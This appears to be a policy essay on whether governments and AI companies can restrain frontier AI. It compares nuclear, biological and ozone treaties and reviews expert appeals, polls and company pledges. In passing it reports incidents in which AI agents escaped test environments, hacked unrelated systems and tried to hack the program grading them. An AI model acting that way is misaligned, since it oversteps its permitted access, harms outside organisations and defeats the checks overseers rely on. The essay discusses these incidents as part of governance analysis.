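Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without being able to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the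 plan went no further because it lacked Soviet consent.

A more generous offer might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet spies had already stolen much of the design. American officials overestimated how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949.

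The dispute over who goes first could easily return with AI. A freeze on frontier training would leave the United States ahead, and Beijing could object, much as Moscow did in 1946. But the United States and China are closer in capability than the superpowers were then. China already has advanced systems and trails by months, so both sides could stop on the same day, and neither would have to disarm while the other kept a monopoly.

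### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: restraint for everyone else

The superpowers found it much easier to agree on limits for other countries. By the mid-1960s, several years after Ireland began its campaign, Washington and Moscow both wanted to prevent, among other things, a West German bomb. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

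The treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though neither superpower had to give up any warheads to join.

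Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit the nuclear material records of members without nuclear weapons, put seals on containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It aims to detect missing separated plutonium within about a month, because a state with a finished design could turn it into a weapon within weeks. The agency therefore bases the speed of its inspections on how fast a cheater could move, and an AI agreement would have to do the same.

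Inspectors can miss activities that a state doesn't declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while the International Atomic Energy Agency was regularly inspecting its declared sites. In 1997 the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

The penalties depend on the great powers. When the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The agency's board reported Iran again in September 2026, this time for refusing inspectors access to sites that the United States and Israel had bombed the year before. The vote was 23 to 3, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which hold vetoes, opposed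 the move. The inspection system was the same as in 2006, but the great powers no longer agreed.

Force has not restored the inspections either. In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss them while American threats of attack continued, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iranian members of parliament were debating that month whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). North Korea announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and heavy sanctions have not made it disarm.

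Even so, the bomb has spread far less than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Today nine do, and three of them (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason, because the United States also protected its allies and pressured them. In the 1970s and 1980s it used that influence to stop weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan.

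The treaty has done much less to restrain the nuclear powers. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly through cuts that Washington and Moscow agreed between themselves or made on their own. Their last remaining treaty expired in February 2026, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes. In May, for the third review conference in a row, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over one paragraph.

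An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would suit both great powers, since they would gain from keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and hostile states, but it would not limit their race with each other. It would also need a lasting way to separate the countries allowed to have such systems from the rest. The nuclear treaty could use a date because building a bomb stayed difficult and expensive for decades afterwards. The compute needed for a given level of AI falls quickly, so the excluded countries would keep catching up with what the leaders could do when they signed.

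### The Biological Weapons Convention: great powers without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and scientists had warned that an American germ program would mainly show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons the year before, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

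The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty, but it began to cheat almost immediately. Within two years of signing, it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug industry and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the program only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, almost 20 years after the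 breach began.

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would expose secrets of its biodefense work and its drug companies without catching determined cheaters. This was another case of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, in which inspections thorough enough to detect cheating also reveal too many secrets.

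The convention did have some effect. The American program stayed closed, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. The main warning for AI is that great-power signatures are little proof of compliance without inspections. A joint statement by the United States and China against uncontrolled superintelligence would be worth having, but it would not show whether either had stopped working on it.

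### The Montreal Protocol: when joining paid

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The UN Environment Programme then brought governments together, and Canada and the Nordic countries joined the United States in pressing for controls. The European Community, home to several large producers, resisted. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring.

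Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone loss. At first it required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out and extended it to other chemicals.

The drafters set the protocol to take effect once 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. It could not start without most of the big users, but no single country could block it, as one can block the nuclear test ban. Members also had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose much of its market, which helped make the treaty self-enforcing in Barrett's sense.

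Substitutes for CFCs kept the cost of the Montreal Protocol low. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years, and it could expect to sell them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 they could also draw on a fund that richer countries paid into, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards.

A breach in the 2010s shows how enforcement worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been close to zero, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China without any inspectors going there, because the gas drifted across the border. The Chinese authorities shut down illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

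Members have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals. According to a 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. None of the other five treaties has come as close to meeting its goals.

Some designs for an AI coalition copy the Montreal Protocol's trade limits but apply them to chips instead of chemicals. The rest of the protocol is harder to copy because CFCs were a minor product, and no government believed that being the last to make them would let it dominate the others.

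### Which cases does AI resemble?

Who has to start depends on what a treaty would forbid. The great powers agreed to give up germ weapons because they had an alternative they preferred. They had no such alternative to nuclear weapons, so they kept them. Frontier AI is already valuable to the American and Chinese economies and armed forces, so a broad limit on it looks more like nuclear disarmament. A narrower ban, such as one on AI built to design pathogens, would require them to give up much less. A ban on superintelligence falls somewhere in between. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no state would have to give up something it already has, but the chips, data centers and researchers that could produce it already make money.

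An AI system is also easier to detect during training than afterward. A large training run, like uranium enrichment, needs special equipment in big buildings that inspectors can find. A finished model is more like a culture of anthrax, because someone can copy its files onto portable drives and hide them. A rule about training could therefore borrow from nuclear inspections, but a rule about who may possess a model would run into the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention. A secret training run releases nothing that drifts across borders as CFC-11 did, though its demand for electricity and chips might be detectable from abroad.

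The notice period for withdrawal would matter more in an AI treaty than it has in most earlier treaties. Members can leave the mine ban treaty with six months' notice and the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three. A training run the size of Grok 4's can take less than five months. If an AI treaty copied either notice period, a state could give notice and have a new frontier model around the time its partners were free to respond in kind, or soon after.

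Existing models and specialized systems could meet much of the civilian demand for AI, as new coolants did for CFCs, but they could not replace a decisive military advantage. None of the six attempts got a great power to give up such an advantage without a substitute, which fits what Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found. A state can do without the advantage only if it is confident that its rival lacks it too, and that confidence again depends on inspection.

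In one respect AI is more like CFCs than nuclear weapons. A country that made CFCs damaged its own population's health along with everyone else's, and a country that loses control of an AI system would be among the first to suffer. If both great powers believed this, restraint could last as it can in the high-risk game, no matter who first proposed the treaty. Governments acted on incomplete science in 1987, but they had measurements of the ozone hole over Antarctica and an agreed list of chemicals to cut. There is no comparable measurement for loss of control over AI, and scientists would first have to agree on what a treaty should restrict.

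## Do scientists and the public agree on what to forbid?

Many leading AI scientists, and most people in the countries with good polling, think advanced AI is dangerous and want governments to control it. They agree much less on exactly what a treaty should forbid, and campaigners can hold a government only to a rule that spells out what it must not do.

### Appeals since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, within four months.

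That May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it did not call for anyone to stop anything, people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. Hundreds did, including Bengio's fellow laureate Geoffrey Hinton, several Chinese scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risk of catastrophe from AI in the Bletchley Declaration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats these events as signs that cooperation is becoming easier, but warns that concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

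The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, as did over 90 organizations. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, while OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that the call would change little, largely because of American opposition. The organizers have since held workshops with diplomats, and the UN's human rights chief has also called for red lines, as *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. But with less than four weeks left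 before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any list.

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month after the red lines call. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

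The latest large appeal is narrower. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the scientists want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first. Several models had recently broken out of poorly secured test environments and compromised other systems.

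### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Most of these campaigns began in the West. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings that started in 2023, brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together to write joint statements. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Turing Award winner who taught many of China's technology founders, signed alongside Bengio and Hinton.

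IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about whether it could do any of the other four. According to Fortune (2024), a meeting in Venice six months later proposed that governments, philanthropists and companies pay into international funds for research on safety and verification.

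The statements show that experts on both sides can agree on a text, but not what most scientists in either country think, because the participants chose to attend. The Chinese signatures may also mean that Beijing tolerates the position. Chinese experts can advise the state only within political limits, and prominent scientists would probably not keep signing if the leadership found the position unacceptable. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar warnings from other Chinese experts and officials, but MIRI, a Californian research institute, campaigns for a halt and chose its examples with that in mind.

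### Could an inspector recognize a violation?

MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty with measurable limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². An inspector would find it harder to check compliance with the better-known appeals.

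| Proposal | What it would forbid | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training compute, if the parties defined "powerful" that way |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nothing | Nothing |
| IDAIS Beijing statement, 2024 | Five dangerous abilities or behaviors | Test results for some, such as self-copying; "undue" power has no agreed test |
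| Red lines call, 2025 | Whatever governments agree on | Depends on the lines they choose |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | The finished system, when it may be too late |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips and how long they run |

The red lines campaign leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance, AI that poses as human, and systems that nobody can switch off. Leaving the choice open helped the call attract signatures but postponed the hardest negotiation. The organizers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, among them help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and children's safety. A rule in any of these areas would still have to define the forbidden act.

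In September 2026 the organizers became more specific. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and to set a common threshold that outsiders can verify, but does not propose one. Engineers already use AI to write code for new models, so negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement separates ordinary research from the forbidden kind.

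A ban on superintelligence would likewise need a limit that applies before anyone builds it. Scher and colleagues set theirs at about a twentieth of the compute that trained GPT-4. This would stop developers from training new models at a scale that is now routine, though people could keep using existing ones. Signing the superintelligence statement does not commit anyone to this limit, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

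The statement's condition for lifting the ban is also hard to apply. Finke points out that governments might disagree with an expert council about how to weigh unemployment against rogue AI, or about how much risk to accept. They might see its verdict as an intrusion on their sovereignty and refuse to join.

### Scientists who reject the premise

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter. Reuters reports that he regards the recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of a threat to human existence. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires, and that engineers can build safe goals into later systems.

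Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions take decades to absorb a powerful invention, which leaves time to adapt. They fear that restricting who may build AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile. The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized the 2023 pause letter because they wanted regulation to target harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission.

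It is hard to say how common these views are. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a very large minority for such a serious danger, but it falls short of the "broad scientific consensus" that campaigners refer to.

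The objections are stronger against some rules than others. A ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who thinks it is decades away or easy to control. A containment standard would still be useful on LeCun's view, because such standards are meant to prevent engineering failures. An agreement that needs support from most scientists would therefore do better to start with containment.

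### What the public wants

Polls show widespread worry about AI among Americans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults surveyed in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

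Support for a halt depends on the other options in the poll. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options on the pace of AI development, 30 percent chose to stop work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow it down. In the same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill that includes a halt.

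The effect is clearest in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When asked to agree or disagree, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. In another question, voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Respondents had volunteered for online surveys, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large swing between questions.

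Campaigners often cite Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its superintelligence statement. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either never exist or wait until developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only 30 percent chose "never". Respondents had first read a description of the technology's promise and its "extreme risks", which many would not otherwise have had in mind. They also strongly supported both regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software, which are very different systems. Their answers look more like a general wish for control than a preference for one rule.

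### Does a race with China change their minds?

Mentioning China reduces support for caution, but usually not below half. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents considered that China might lead in AI. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 still preferred stricter rules when told that China might take the lead as a result. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, while two in ten favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

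These questions concern American rules that China need not follow. A treaty would bind both countries, which should make restraint more attractive, but only to people who expect China to comply. In the New Majority poll, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Fear of falling behind is also easy to arouse. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of Americans believe China is ahead in AI and 12 percent believe the United States is, although the capability measures show the United States ahead.

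The best international evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first.

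The preference for international rules was only about a quarter as large, and it came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so public demand for an international agreement is weakest in the two countries whose consent matters most. The survey also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, so it cannot show how people would vote on a ban on superintelligence.

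People who fear AI do not always support limits on it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. Some may want their own army to have a dangerous technology before an enemy does, which is also the reasoning behind an arms race.

### How far to trust Chinese polls

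Chinese respondents are much more optimistic about AI than American ones. In a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In 2024, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI last among threats to human existence, according to the Jamestown Foundation, although they strongly favored government regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's 2,036 Chinese respondents were also among the strongest supporters of regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was small enough to be due to chance.

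Wang (2026) warns in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* against taking this optimism at face value. The state censors criticism of its AI policy and has crushed the independent groups that might organize opposition. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticized digital surveillance on social media, the authorities deleted the posts and suspended the account. Some people may be sincerely optimistic because they rarely encounter criticism, and others may hide their doubts from pollsters.

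Chinese poll responses are probably most reliable when no answer is politically risky. People can safely say that the government should regulate AI, since it already does, but not that the government should abandon a national priority. The polls are therefore a poor guide to how many people would welcome a halt. Even an accurate poll would put little pressure on leaders who do not face competitive elections.

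### How consensus could bind a state

Expert agreement can influence governments without a public campaign. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and its remedy. Officials turn to these specialists on technical questions they cannot judge themselves, and some of the specialists take government posts and write the policy. Emanuel Adler traced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses partly to this process. American strategists developed the idea that defenses could make war more likely, and Soviet scientists heard it at the Pugwash conferences, an earlier counterpart to the IDAIS meetings on AI.

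If this were happening in AI, advisers in Washington and Beijing would use the same definition of a forbidden act, and that shared definition would lead their governments to accept a burdensome limit. China has some of the necessary connections between experts and government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the red lines call, has led a committee that advises the government on AI governance. In Washington, Swartz notes, President Trump and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead. Until October 2026, the administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests.

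The other mechanism depends on imitation. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998 that campaigners must first persuade states one at a time, but that once about a third have adopted a norm, others quickly follow to protect their standing. A third of the UN's members would be 64 states. According to AI Safety Connect, more than 27 heads of state and government back a September 2026 statement that AI must remain under human control. Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that the early adopters must include the states that the norm needs to achieve its purpose, which for frontier AI means the United States and China.

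A growing list of signatories would be weak evidence of such a cascade, because states can later withdraw, as some did from the landmine treaty. It would be stronger evidence if a state gave up something it wanted, or if a violator felt obliged to lie, as the Soviet Union did about the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk. Several leading AI companies, by contrast, say openly that they intend to build superintelligence.

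## Can AI companies slow down together across borders?

AI companies could slow frontier development without waiting for a treaty if enough of them agreed to and kept their word. They have made joint safety promises since 2024, and in September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked the company's rivals to slow down with it.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

On paper, American and Chinese developers have already promised to stop if a model is too risky. In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American and one, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), was Chinese. Four more joined later, among them the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to define, before a summit in Paris the following February, how much risk from a model would be too much. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a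 model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below that level.

The promise has had little force. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and Zhipu was not one of them. The companies chose their own thresholds, could rewrite them, and faced no penalty under the commitments for ignoring them. In April 2025 OpenAI reasoned like a player in a prisoner's dilemma when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

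California later gave the idea some legal force. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework. Few companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would change their plans to avoid that fine.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. As late as June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he mainly wanted governments to step in against dangerous systems and democratic countries to keep their lead. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the whole industry had to improve its models more slowly.

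Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI does more of the work of building its successors. He fears that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

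That forecast is one executive's judgment, and LeCun sees the recent incidents as engineering failures. But Amodei's case for slowing down also rests on what researchers could do with the time. He says developers would not have known how to use extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Current models show these faults, so researchers can study them. He thinks spending an extra year or two on that work could greatly reduce the risk.

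Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so.

### Three steps, one of which binds anybody

Amodei's first step is to put evaluators from outside organizations inside each frontier company, with the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Their presence would make it possible to check the rest of the plan. For example, a company that promised to test a model for three months would find it hard to skip the tests with evaluators on site.

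Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' power, because they can only report, whereas bank supervisors act for a government that can order a bank to change what it does.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of everyone. It is the only one of the three steps that binds anyone, and Anthropic can withdraw its commitment whenever it chooses. In October 2026 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had begun work on these terms. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential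 information and ask them to delay publication.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Nearly all the leading developers outside China are American, so in practice most of the companies in the agreement would answer to one government, with a few exceptions such as Mistral in France. Nobody has yet agreed to such a limit.

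In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, limited to what they can verify. Companies would not take part in that negotiation, so at this point Amodei's plan becomes state-led. In his November sequel, he names China as the partner and asks Washington to keep its export controls on chips in the meantime. Beijing could object to keeping the controls, much as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan.

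### How his rivals responded

By 12 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had both backed Amodei's call to slow AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman wrote in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*), and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

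The agreement did not extend to the whole industry. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was describing a split over a coordinated slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Some were inside the companies that had just endorsed pacing, which was easy to endorse because nobody had proposed a speed. On 29 September OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Altman put off the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", yet OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

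### The White House Accord

On the same day, 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The accord covers AI in general rather than superintelligence in the usual sense, because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

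webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards.

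The clause on hacking responds to real events. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, companies have a duty to have controls, but no model or training run is off limits. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord states no penalty for a company that ignores them.

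The accord also sets no limit on the rate of progress. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas Amodei's second step would have companies act jointly. The outside auditors resemble his embedded evaluators, but the text does not give them an employee's access. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start". David Sacks was more satisfied and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. All six companies are American, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among them. By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

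### From a pledge to a proposed law

Six weeks or so after the signing, Amodei turned to Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments by developers
- testing and auditing of their models
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a limit on the pace of frontier development in general

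The first three would write into law what some companies already do. The last two would be new and are the hardest to define. A speed limit must be set in some unit, but training compute becomes a poorer proxy for capability over time, and a cap on benchmark scores would reward developers for hiding what their models can do. The essay calls itself an early outline, and if it became law, it would bind only developers within reach of the United States.

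Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, including its work with embedded evaluators, and hopes to formalize them. He still describes stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could make AI safe.

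### Why the companies need governments

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release better models before a certain date, a court could see three competitors restricting what they sell. In a close precedent, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay equipment that would cut pollution. The case ended in a settlement that prohibited such agreements.

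Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from bidding against each other on price, though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An agreement across borders would also have to satisfy authorities outside the United States. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

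Companies can share safety research or adopt common tests at much less legal risk than they can jointly limit their speed, so part of Amodei's second step could begin now. For a joint limit on speed, Congress could grant an exemption or set the limit itself, in which case each company would simply be obeying the law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. There is some reason for suspicion, because companies allowed to agree on when to release products are well placed to agree on prices or shut out newcomers. A legal limit that applies to everyone would be less likely to lead to such collusion.

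An exemption would not stop companies from staying outside the agreement. As with Barrett's environmental treaties, an outsider would benefit from whatever safety the slowdown produced, and here it could also take the lead. The members would have few ways to pressure it, and jointly refusing to sell it chips or cloud services could also break competition law.

Investors add to the pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, described how it could become worth more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, so shareholders cannot easily force it to hurry. But it still needs investors' money to buy computing power, and they could invest in a faster rival instead.

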